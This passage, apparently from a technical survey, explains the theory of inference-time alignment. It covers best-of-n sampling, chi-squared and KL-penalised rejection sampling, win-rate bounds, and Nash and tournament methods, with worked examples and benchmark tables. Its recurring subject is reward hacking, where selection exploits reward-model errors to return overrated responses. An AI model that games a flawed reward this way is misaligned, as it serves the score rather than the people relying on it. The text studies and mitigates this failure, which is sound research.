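The last step is the rejection sampling described earlier, but M is never below the largest weight, so the cutoff removes nothing.

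Suppose five draws have learned rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with R_max = 1 and β = 0.1. If all five kept a positive weight, λ would be the mean reward minus β, or 0.4. But two of the rewards are below 0.4, so their weights can't be positive. The algorithm drops the lowest reward, 0.1, and solves again, which gives λ = 0.475. Dropping 0.3 then gives 0.533, and dropping 0.5 gives 0.55. The algorithm stops there because 0.55 lies between the highest dropped reward, 0.5, and the lowest remaining one, 0.7.

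The two remaining weights are (0.7 − 0.55)/0.1 = 1.5 and (0.9 − 0.55)/0.1 = 3.5. They add up to 5, so the average over the five draws is 1, as required. M is 4.5, so the algorithm accepts the two responses with probabilities 1/3 and 7/9. The table shows the resulting policy if the five draws represent the base model exactly, along with two alternatives.

| Learned reward | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | KL, β = 0.1 |
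|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 28% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 36% | 86% |

Five draws are too few for this β. Each new draw passes with probability 1/M, or 22%, so there is a 28% chance that all five fail.

### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of Huang, Block and colleagues states that if n is at least of order R_max/β, up to a logarithmic factor, regret against any comparator is at most a constant times

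√C × ε_RM + βC + ε_RM²/β

As in the guarantee for χPO, the three terms are the effect of reward errors on the comparator's responses, the bias, and the overoptimization error. The proof follows the earlier argument for penalised training and adds two losses, one from estimating λ and one from the chance that every draw fails. Each loss is at most ε_RM when n is large enough.

Setting β = ε_RM/√C makes all three terms equal to √C × ε_RM, so the regret bound matches the universal lower bound up to a constant. In the earlier example with R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, this β is about 0.003. With the constants from the proof, the regret bound is 0.11. The corresponding bound for best-of-n at its best n is 0.63, or 0.34 with the sharper inequality.

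The developer usually doesn't know C or ε_RM, so β will often be wrong. If it is off by a factor of k in either direction, the sum of the last two terms grows by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2, which is about 5 when k = 10.

At the best β, the number of draws is of order √C × R_max/ε_RM. This matches the lower bound from the two-outcome pair, again up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm is close to optimal in computation as well. In the example, R_max/β is 316. Once λ is known, the chance that 1,500 draws all fail is less than 1%. The proof requires a few hundred thousand draws because it uses a loose inequality to show that the estimate of λ is accurate.

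### Why extra draws do not lower the floor

The regret bound does not contain n. Extra draws bring the output closer to the penalised policy, but β alone determines what that policy is. That policy's density ratio never exceeds R_max/β + 1, whereas the limit for best-of-n is n, which rises with each extra draw.

In the earlier example where best-of-n fails at large n, the base model gives a good response half the time, an overrated response one time in 2,000, and filler otherwise. The true rewards are 1, 0.68 and 0, and the learned rewards are 0.99, 1 and 0, so ε_RM is 0.01. With 10,000 draws, best-of-n almost always finds and returns the overrated response, for a regret of 0.32. The chi-squared-penalised policy with β = 0.007 gives that response a density ratio of 3.4, so the policy returns it less than 0.2% of the time. Its regret is about 0.0005 however many draws the developer makes.

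Huang, Block and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. It guarantees only that regret stays below the bound once n is large enough. As they acknowledge, an algorithm that does better than the bound at some n may get worse as n rises. In the five-reward example, any β of 0.04 or less leaves weight only on the top response. With few draws and a small β, the algorithm can therefore favour the highest score as strongly as best-of-n does, but this preference weakens as the sample grows.

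### The cost of sampling with a KL penalty

Rejection sampling also works for a KL-penalised policy, whose density ratio is proportional to e^(r̂/β). The sampler accepts a response with probability e^((r̂ − R_max)/β), and on average it needs

e^(R_max/β) / (average of e^(r̂/β) under the base model)

draws. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that this can be of order e^(R_max/β), or about 485 million when R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. The chi-squared penalty needs about 21 at most.

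The number of draws needed grows exponentially only when high learned rewards are extremely rare. If learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL-penalised policy needs about 1/β = 20 draws at β = 0.05, and the chi-squared one needs about 6. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a simpler method, Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with a random n, and proves that it comes very close to the KL-penalised policy when rewards are uniform.

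Comparing the number of draws each penalty requires at equal β is also misleading, because the same β gives penalties of very different strength. In the earlier example of a high-scoring set with base probability 10^−6, the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.05 returns a response from the set 99.8% of the time. Any method that only draws complete responses needs about 900,000 draws to come within 0.1 of that policy. The chi-squared-penalised policy returns a response from the set only 21 times in a million, and it needs few draws because it stays so close to the base model. A KL penalty with β = 0.33 would give almost the same policy and require almost the same number of draws.

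A fairer comparison sets the same limit on the reward lost to each penalty. To keep the bias against a comparator below δ, a KL penalty needs β of about δ/KL, which can take e^(R_max × KL/δ) draws. The chi-squared penalty needs β of about 2δ/(C − 1), which takes about R_max × (C − 1)/(2δ) draws. For the comparator in the rare-set case, with R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the KL penalty takes 1.6 billion draws in the worst case and the chi-squared penalty takes 100,000.

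Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce the computation needed for KL-penalised sampling by accepting or rejecting at each step of generation rather than only after a complete response. They first train a model to estimate the value of each partial response, defined as the logarithm of the average of e^(reward/β) over the ways the base model might complete it. A plain sampler compares this value with a fixed upper limit and rejects most proposals when the limit is far too high. Madhow and colleagues replace the limit with a learned baseline that depends on the response so far, and allow the value to exceed it with a small probability. A lower baseline reduces the number of draws but makes the output less accurate.

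In their test on a two-dimensional problem where the rewarded region has a probability of about 0.001, the method used 5.5 times the computation of a single sample, compared with 69 times for plain stepwise rejection. They also asked LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. At β = 0.1, the learned baseline raised the average reward from 0.77 to 0.92 with 1.59 times the base model's computation. Plain rejection needed 12.6 times the base model's computation to reach the same reward, and best-of-2 reached 0.89 with twice the computation.

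The limit of 900,000 draws applies only to methods that can't evaluate partial responses, so these results are consistent with it. The theory still contains an exponential. The method's total variation distance from the exact KL-penalised policy is at most ½e^(2B) times the square root of the summed squared errors in the value estimates, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. If rewards run from −½ to ½ and β is 0.05, the factor ½e^(2B) is about 243 million. In the worst case, the method needs extremely accurate value estimates instead of an extremely large number of draws. Even a perfect sampler for the KL-penalised policy would reproduce that policy's weakness to rare reward errors.

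### Experiments on maths and multiple-choice questions

Huang, Block and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and the college maths and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), GEMMA-RM (2 billion), LLAMA-RM (3 billion) and ARMO-RM (8 billion). For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from this pool. They mainly compared best-of-n with n = 8,192 to InferenceTimePessimism with the same budget and the best β.

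The table gives results for the base model Mistral-7B. Each figure is the percentage change from the base model's accuracy, so a rise from 40% to 42% would count as +5%.

| Task | Method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chi-squared | +4.2 ± 1.8 | +25.4 ± 1.9 | +57.3 ± 1.8 | +53.2 ± 1.8 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-n | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +22.5 ± 2.1 | +58.3 ± 1.9 | +63.7 ± 1.8 |
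| MMLU | Chi-squared | +1.3 ± 7.3 | +14.6 ± 7.7 | +35.0 ± 9.2 | +24.6 ± 8.2 |
| MMLU | Best-of-n | −1.7 ± 8.8 | +12.7 ± 9.9 | +37.4 ± 9.7 | +22.2 ± 9.9 |
| MATH | Chi-squared | +10.3 ± 6.5 | +46.2 ± 8.4 | +129.6 ± 11.6 | +91.4 ± 9.4 |
| MATH | Best-of-n | −20.1 ± 8.3 | +47.5 ± 9.1 | +133.1 ± 12.2 | +102.1 ± 10.3 |

The penalty helps most when the reward model is weak. On GSM8K with OASST, Mistral-7B does worse with best-of-n than with a single random response, but slightly better with InferenceTimePessimism. With ARMO-RM, the strongest reward model on this task, best-of-n does better by about ten points. Across the paper's 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in 28, best-of-n has the higher average in 15, and one is a tie. With OASST, InferenceTimePessimism never has the lower average, but with ARMO-RM it does in 7 of 11 cases.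 Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism because Huang, Block and colleagues tuned β but fixed n at a value where best-of-n is likely to overoptimise. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is chosen well, and they attribute this to the true reward in these tasks being either 0 or 1. This is the flat case, where C = C_∞ and best-of-n with the right n is near-optimal. If the base model answers a question correctly a third of the time, C is 3 and the theory gives an n of roughly 14 for ε_RM = 0.01. They expect InferenceTimePessimism to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer rewards, such as grading a whole proof instead of its final answer.

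This explains why a tuned best-of-n is hard to beat, but not why InferenceTimePessimism loses by ten points at n = 8,192. Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that the penalty is too cautious when a reward model separates correct responses from incorrect ones well. The choice of β probably also matters. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring response keeps any weight, and in the experiments the algorithm also returns that response if every draw fails. A small enough β should therefore match best-of-n. Given the ten-point gap, the experiments probably did not include values that low.

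For a range of β, performance stayed almost steady or rose as n increased, though avoiding overoptimisation entirely usually required tuning. The clearest exception was a small dip at low β, which the paper attributes to the fallback to best-of-n. A trial on 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o-mini, was too noisy to tell which method performed better.

### Later tests

The base models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about 7 billion parameters. Two papers from 2026 study the same problem, again with small models, and both describe the chi-squared penalty as too conservative.

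Using the same four reward models and up to 1,024 draws, Hsu and colleagues found that the chi-squared method avoided reward hacking but soon stopped improving. Their own method, Best-of-Tails, estimates the distribution of the highest scores for each prompt and uses it to choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared. It outperformed both extremes on MATH with Mistral-7B and GEMMA-RM, and matched the better extreme in other settings.

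However, their formula for the chi-squared method differs from the original. It gives each response a weight of 1 + r̂/β without solving for λ, so a response's probability approaches zero only if its learned reward is zero and β approaches zero. In the five-reward example, this formula would return the best response only 36% of the time even with the smallest β, the same as the original algorithm at β = 0.5. The original returns it 70% of the time at β = 0.1 and always at β = 0.04. If the experiments follow the formula, the early plateau is weak evidence about InferenceTimePessimism.

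A more fundamental objection comes from *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which shares an author, Block, with the original paper. The chi-squared penalty treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Two responses with the same learned reward always get the same density ratio, even if one is an ordinary solution and the other is gibberish that scores well.

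Their alternative lowers the score of each response according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical base-model responses. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the learned reward and return the response with the highest adjusted score. This penalty is closer to the bandit penalty, which was larger for arms with less data, than to a penalty on the whole distribution. The method also uses information outside the sample-and-evaluate model, so the lower bound of order √C × ε_RM need not apply.

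Yu and colleagues tested this method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Learned reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
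| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduces the damage from extra draws, even though the small network was trained only on GSM8K prompts. But on the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response works best. Much of the gain there therefore comes from avoiding a poor reward model, and the penalty might help less with a stronger one. The test also measures accuracy, as do most of the tests by Huang, Block and colleagues. For win rate, Sriraman and Block show that a simple variant of best-of-n eliminates reward hacking and is statistically optimal.

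## When a different goal calls for a different coverage measure

At the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block called the assumption behind the chi-squared results, a small chi-squared divergence, "somewhat ad hoc" because it follows from choosing to measure a reward model by its squared error. When they change both the goal and the measure of error, excess mass replaces the chi-squared coefficient. Other goals, such as returning several answers or satisfying a group whose preferences conflict, lead to other coverage measures.

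### Win rate and pairwise error

A method's win rate is the probability that its response has a higher true reward than a random response from the base model, with ties counting as half:

win rate = Pr(r*(y) > r*(y′)) + ½ Pr(r*(y) = r*(y′))

Here y comes from the method and y′ from the base model. The win rate depends only on how r* orders responses, so a response better than 90% of the base model's output has a win rate of about 0.9, however much better it is. Regret now means the comparator's win rate minus the method's.

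Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error in a similar way, by comparing how the reward functions r̂ and r* rank two responses drawn from the base model. The disagreement is 1 if the two rankings are opposite, ½ if only one of them is a tie, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error ε_pw is the average disagreement. Training on comparisons reduces a quantity closer to ε_pw than to squared error.

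A small error of one kind does not guarantee a small error of the other. If r̂ is ten times r*, the pairwise error is zero but the squared error can be large. Conversely, if 90% of the base model's responses have almost the same true reward, random noise in r̂ can change their order. In Sriraman and Block's construction, the pairwise error is at least 0.2 however small the noise.

### Why excess mass replaces the chi-squared coefficient

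Pairwise error averages the disagreements without squaring them, and no disagreement exceeds 1. To bound the error under another policy, we can therefore split the policy's density ratio at any M. The part up to M multiplies the average error by at most M. The part above M has total probability E_M, and each unit of it adds at most 1. So

|true win rate − learned win rate| ≤ M × ε_pw + E_M

where the learned win rate uses r̂ in place of r*, and E_M is the policy's excess mass. Sriraman and Block prove that the same expression, with E_M for the comparator, limits every sampling method. For any method there are rewards and a comparator for which regret is at least a constant times

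the minimum over M ≥ 1 of (M × ε_pw + E_M)

In the proof, every response has the same learned reward. At least half of the base model's output consists of responses that the method returns at most twice as often as the base model does. The true reward is 1 on a subset of these responses with base probability ε, and 0 on all other responses. The method returns this subset with probability at most 2ε, so a comparator that returns it with probability M*ε has a win rate at least (M* − 2)ε/2 higher than the method's. When M* is at least 4, this difference is at least a quarter of the trade-off's value, which is M*ε as long as M*ε is at most 1.

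Best-of-n with a well-chosen n nearly matches this limit. The proof compares it with a rejection sampler, as in the expected-reward analysis, and gives

regret ≤ (n + M + 1) × ε_pw + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε_pw)

Best-of-n is therefore optimal up to a logarithm. The theorem as stated includes an extra logarithm that is unnecessary for the proof. In the exponential-tail case with t = 1/2, C is infinite but E_M is only 1/(4M). If ε_pw is 0.0001, the best trade-off is 0.01, at M = 50, and the bound for best-of-n reaches its minimum of 0.03 at about 144 draws.

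When only C is known, the trade-off becomes √(C × ε_pw), using E_M ≤ C/(4M). This resembles √C × ε_RM, but ε_pw is roughly a probability of misranking a pair, while ε_RM is the size of a typical error.

Computation is again a separate limit. Even with an exact reward model, it can take about 390 draws to match a flat comparator with C_∞ = 100 to within 0.01.

The guarantee also requires very accurate rankings. If a reward model misranks 5% of pairs, the bound for best-of-n exceeds 1 at 20 draws and is therefore uninformative.

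### Sampling from the top fraction

Drawing too many responses can still cause reward hacking, because the error term grows with the number drawn, n. Sriraman and Block remove this problem with a small change. Their method ranks the n responses by learned reward and returns a random one from the top n/M, rounded up. With n = 1,000 and M = 50, it picks at random from the 20 highest-ranked responses.

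The density ratio of this method never exceeds M, however large n is, and its regret is at most a constant times

E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/n

Extra draws therefore only lower the bound. In the exponential-tail example, the constants in the proof allow a bound of about 0.014 at M = 35 when n is large.

As n grows, the method approaches the policy that maximises expected learned reward minus R_max × E_M. The penalty subtracts R_max for each unit of probability that pushes a density ratio above M, and no gain in reward can outweigh that. The best policy therefore gives every response in the top 1/M a ratio of exactly M. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant method where reward hacking at large n is not a concern.

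### How the chi-squared penalty can fail on win rate

Sriraman and Block also prove that a chi-squared penalty can do arbitrarily worse than sampling from the top fraction. For any factor c, there is a problem where the penalised policy's win-rate regret is at least c times as high, even with the best β. One instance of their construction has three responses:

| Response | Base probability | Learned reward | True reward |
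|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.0996 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.0004 | 1 | 0 |

Sampling from the top tenth returns the overrated response 0.4% of the time and has a regret of 0.004. The chi-squared penalty makes density ratios grow linearly with the learned reward, and the overrated response scores 20 times as high as the good one. At the best β, the penalised policy returns the overrated response 7.4% of the time and has a regret of 0.07. A smaller β would make that response more common, and a larger β would bring back ordinary responses.

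This does not contradict the guarantee for expected reward. The pairwise error is only 0.0008 because the reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, but it underrates both badly, so ε_RM is 0.56. A comparator that always gives the good response has C of about 10, so √C × ε_RM is 1.8, more than the full reward range. The squared error is at least 1/8 in every instance of the construction, because the ordinary response makes up at least half of the base model's output and its learned reward is off by one half.

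The scale of the scores causes the failure, and changing the scale can remove it. If we replace each learned reward with the response's percentile among base-model responses, counting ties as half, the good and overrated responses score 0.95 and 0.9998. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.05 then has a regret of 0.0042, almost the same as sampling from the top tenth.

This works in general when learned rewards have no ties. With percentile scores, a penalised policy that uses only the top 1/M of responses has density ratios of at most 2M. Its learned win rate is 1 − 1/(3M), higher than that of any policy with ratios of at most M. Its regret is therefore at most E_M + 3M × ε_pw, so this policy is also optimal up to a constant.

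### Choosing between win rate and expected reward

If every response is either right or wrong, methods rank the same by win rate as by accuracy, because a gain in win rate is exactly half the gain in accuracy. When rewards are graded, the ranking can depend on which goal is used.

Win rate is the natural choice when people can say which of two responses they prefer but not by how much. Many evaluations of chat assistants work this way. But win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is. A method that slightly improves 60% of responses and makes the other 40% dangerous still has a win rate of 0.6. A developer who cares about rare, serious failures needs a reward that measures their severity, even if the scale depends partly on judgement.

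Win rate also barely separates good responses from much better ones when the opponent is weak. Suppose 0.5% of the base model's responses are excellent, with reward 1, another 0.5% are near misses, with reward 0.01, and the rest have reward 0. A reward model that swaps the top two groups but ranks everything else correctly has a pairwise error of only 0.00005. Best-of-1,000 sampling with this reward model almost always returns a near miss. Compared with a policy that always gives excellent responses, its expected reward is 0.98 lower, but its win rate against the base model is only 0.005 lower. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error never guarantees a small regret in expected reward. Their proof uses unbounded rewards, but this example shows that the problem also occurs with bounded rewards.

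A stronger opponent would make the win rate more informative, and benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use one. Sriraman and Block extend their results to any opponent whose density ratio against the base model is at most L. The error term for best-of-n then grows by a factor of L. The bound for the top-fraction method also grows, and its last term shrinks only as √(M/n). The condition on L is awkward because it requires a finite C_∞ for the opponent, though they suggest excess mass could replace C_∞ here too.

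Whether best-of-n is optimal depends more on how error is measured than on the use of win rate as the goal. If the goal is instead expected reward, with rewards between 0 and 1, and mean absolute error replaces ε_pw, the proof for best-of-n gives the same bound and the hidden-set argument gives a matching limit. Best-of-n with the right n is therefore nearly optimal for expected reward too. Sriraman and Block describe its earlier suboptimality as an artefact of the assumptions, and this calculation shows that the assumption responsible is squared error.

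### Returning several answers

Di and colleagues keep squared error but count only the best of k submitted answers. They measure coverage with C, which for their comparator is one divided by the base model's probability of the best answer.

Best-of-Majority samples a number of answers proportional to C, up to logarithmic factors, discards those that appear rarely, and submits the k remaining answers with the highest learned rewards. It reaches the floor of order ε_opt + √(C × ε_RM²/k) described earlier.

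To see why the filter helps, suppose every surviving answer has a base probability of at least about 1/C. If the best answer survives but is not among the k submitted, all k have learned rewards of at least 1 − ε_opt. If their true rewards were all lower than that by more than Δ, together they would add more than kΔ²/C to the mean squared error. So Δ is at most √(C/k) × ε_RM. For C = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, this bound is 0.2 with one submission, 0.1 with four and 0.04 with 25.

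Two simpler methods lack this guarantee. With N draws, best-of-n has worst-case regret of at least order √(N × ε_RM²/k), which grows with N until it reaches a constant. Majority voting submits the k most frequent answers, so if k wrong answers are each more common than the right one, more draws make it more likely to miss the right answer. Weighting the votes by an exact reward model does not always fix this. Di and colleagues report that Best-of-Majority outperforms both methods on maths problems. The filter suits maths because many written solutions share a final answer. Long open-ended responses almost never repeat, so their frequencies would provide little information.

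### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

In Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues also pursue expected reward, but they vary the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt. They penalise the Tsallis divergence, which uses the same sum as the Rényi divergence but without the logarithm:

T_α = (Σ π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) − 1)/(α − 1)

This tends to KL as α approaches 1 and equals C − 1 at α = 2, where C is the coefficient of the policy π. The method samples from its draws with weights

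(1 + (α − 1) r̂(y)/β)^(1/(α−1))

At β = 0.1, a response with learned reward 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one with reward 0.5 in the KL limit. This factor falls to 11 at α = 1.1, 2.5 at α = 1.5 and 1.7 at α = 2, so most of the drop occurs near the KL limit.

The method chooses α from the highest scores. It scales rewards to a maximum of 1 and takes the top K of n responses, where K is about √n. For each of these responses, it divides the distance from 1 to the best score outside the top K by the distance from 1 to the response's own score, then takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms, κ, is large when many responses score close to the maximum. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀). In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median of κ over all prompts, so a prompt with the median κ gets an α of 1.5.

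The regret bound still uses chi-squared coverage for every α, because it still assumes a small squared error. One term in the bound is √(C − 1) times the root-mean-square learned reward. With C = 100 and rewards around 0.5, that term is about 5, although regret cannot exceed 1. Hsu and colleagues therefore set this term aside and choose α to reduce the terms that depend on the method.

Their theoretical case for a strong penalty at large κ is weak. A KL-penalised policy can magnify reward errors by a factor of √C_out, which they bound by about 1 + 1/(4β²κ). A direct calculation for large κ under their model of the scores gives about 1 + (log(1/β) − 0.1)/(2κ). At β = 0.1, the excess over 1 is 1.1/κ instead of 25/κ. With the smaller figure, the terms they minimise favour KL over chi-squared at this β unless ε_RM is at least about half the reward range.

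The experimental evidence is better. Besides the maths and multiple-choice tests, Hsu and colleagues used open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter base model and a second reward model standing in for the true reward. As n grew, Best-of-n eventually overoptimised, their version of the chi-squared method levelled off early, and Best-of-Tails kept a high reward. The value of κ also varied widely between prompts, which supports adapting the penalty. But κ describes the scores and not their errors, so it cannot distinguish a prompt with many excellent responses from one where the reward model overrates many poor ones.

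### Preferences that run in a circle

All the goals so far assume that responses have a consistent order, but a group's preferences may not produce one. Suppose one third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so no reward function can represent the group's preferences.

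Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, treat the problem as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. They measure failure by the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best rival's chance of winning exceeds one half. The method uses a learned preference model, and ε_pref is the root-mean-square error of that model's predicted probabilities on pairs of base-model responses.

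The coverage measure here is the universal coefficient C_uni, the largest chi-squared coefficient of any policy. The policy that attains it always returns the base model's least likely response, so C_uni is one divided by the base probability of that response.

Hosseini and colleagues' first method, Best-of-Nash, draws n responses, applies the preference model to every pair and computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to those responses. If n is at least 4C_uni log(2/ε_pref), the method's duality gap is at most 3C_uni × ε_pref. Their second method, Nash mirror descent, replaces the exact computation with repeated reweighting, and the constant in its bound is 5 instead of 3. They also construct problems where every method has a duality gap of at least C_uni × ε_pref/(2√2).

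The bound is linear in the coverage coefficient C, rather than in √C, because a preference involves two responses and neither has to come from the base model. The density ratio of a pair is the product of two ratios, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a factor of √C for each policy. When the opponent is the base model, one of these factors is 1. In a game the opponent can be any policy, so the bound uses the largest possible coefficient.

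The lower bound does not show that universal coverage is necessary. It uses K equally likely responses, so C_uni = K, but every policy that always gives the same response also has C = K. When Huang, Zhan and colleagues extended χPO to general preferences, they proved that covering the equilibrium alone is not enough for training on preference data.

Suppose the base model gives X and Y half the time each and never gives Z, and people are evenly split between X and Y. In one world, three quarters of people prefer X to Z, and everyone prefers Z to Y. In the other, X and Y swap roles. Always giving X is an equilibrium in the first world, and always giving Y is one in the second. Both policies have C = C_∞ = 2. But responses from the base model never include Z, so no amount of data reveals which world is real. If a learner chooses between X and Y and picks the wrong one, a rival can exploit the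 mistake by giving Z. Mixing responses limits the damage, but every policy still has a duality gap of at least 1/6 in one of the two worlds.

For language models, however, universal coverage is as demanding as the all-policy coefficients of early reinforcement learning. For the 100-token responses considered earlier, C_uni is at least about 10^470, and the theorem requires more draws than that. The guarantee is therefore useful only for small sets of responses, such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

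The methods still work reasonably well in practice. Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses for each of 100 prompts per dataset from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which requires 2,016 comparisons per prompt. A language model judged the results against the datasets' reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent, counting each draw as half a win.

| Method | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
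|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9 | 44.1 | 23.9 |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Nash mirror descent | 73.1 | 67.8 | 46.7 |

On TL;DR, both methods matched a DPO-trained version of the model. These win rates are against fixed answers, whereas the theory concerns the strongest possible rival, so the experiments do not measure the duality gap.

### Learning what counts as a good response

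Nearly all the sampling results take the learned reward or preference model as given and express regret in terms of its error. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) instead studies when a developer can learn to select good responses from labelled examples alone. In its setting, each response is either good or bad, and the true reward function belongs to a known class.

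Their coverage condition requires the base model to give a good response with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. If the comparator is the base model restricted to good responses, this is the flat case, and e^KL, C and C_∞ are all at most 1/γ, so the choice between them doesn't matter here. But the condition must hold prompt by prompt, so it is stricter than a limit on average coverage over a dataset.

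Coverage determines how many candidates the method must draw, and (1/γ) log(2/ε) are enough to fail on at most a fraction ε of prompts. The number of training examples depends on a second quantity, the alignment dimension of the reward class. Given d pairs of responses, each pair to a single prompt, there are 2^d ways to label one response in every pair good and the other bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some choice of pairs lets the class contain a matching reward function for every labeling, so a class of a million reward functions has a dimension of at most 19. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the dimension is finite.

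The method learns to compare two responses, then holds a tournament among candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If every good response beats every bad one, a good response must win. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the tournament has 37 candidates and 666 comparisons, and the proof requires the learned comparator to misjudge at most about one random pair in 27,000. For k candidates, the number of training examples is proportional to d × k²/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

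Selecting a good response can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, the first is always good, and whether the second is good varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. A developer cannot infer the second response's reward on new prompts from any finite dataset, so a learned reward function may wrongly give it a high score. But the alignment dimension is zero, and the developer needs no training data to return the first response if it appears among the draws and the second otherwise. If the first does not appear, the second must be good if the batch contains any good response.

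Pessimism can also fail in this setting. In a variant of the example, there is one unknown prompt on which the second response is the one that is always good. Any new prompt might be this exception, so neither response is good under every reward function that fits the data. A pessimistic learner, which accepts only responses known to be good, would reject both. Always choosing the first response would be wrong on at most one prompt, and if that prompt were common, it would probably appear in the training data.

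The theory does not yet cover graded rewards or a true reward outside the assumed class. It also requires a label for every response in each training batch, but preference datasets usually record only which of two responses a person preferred.
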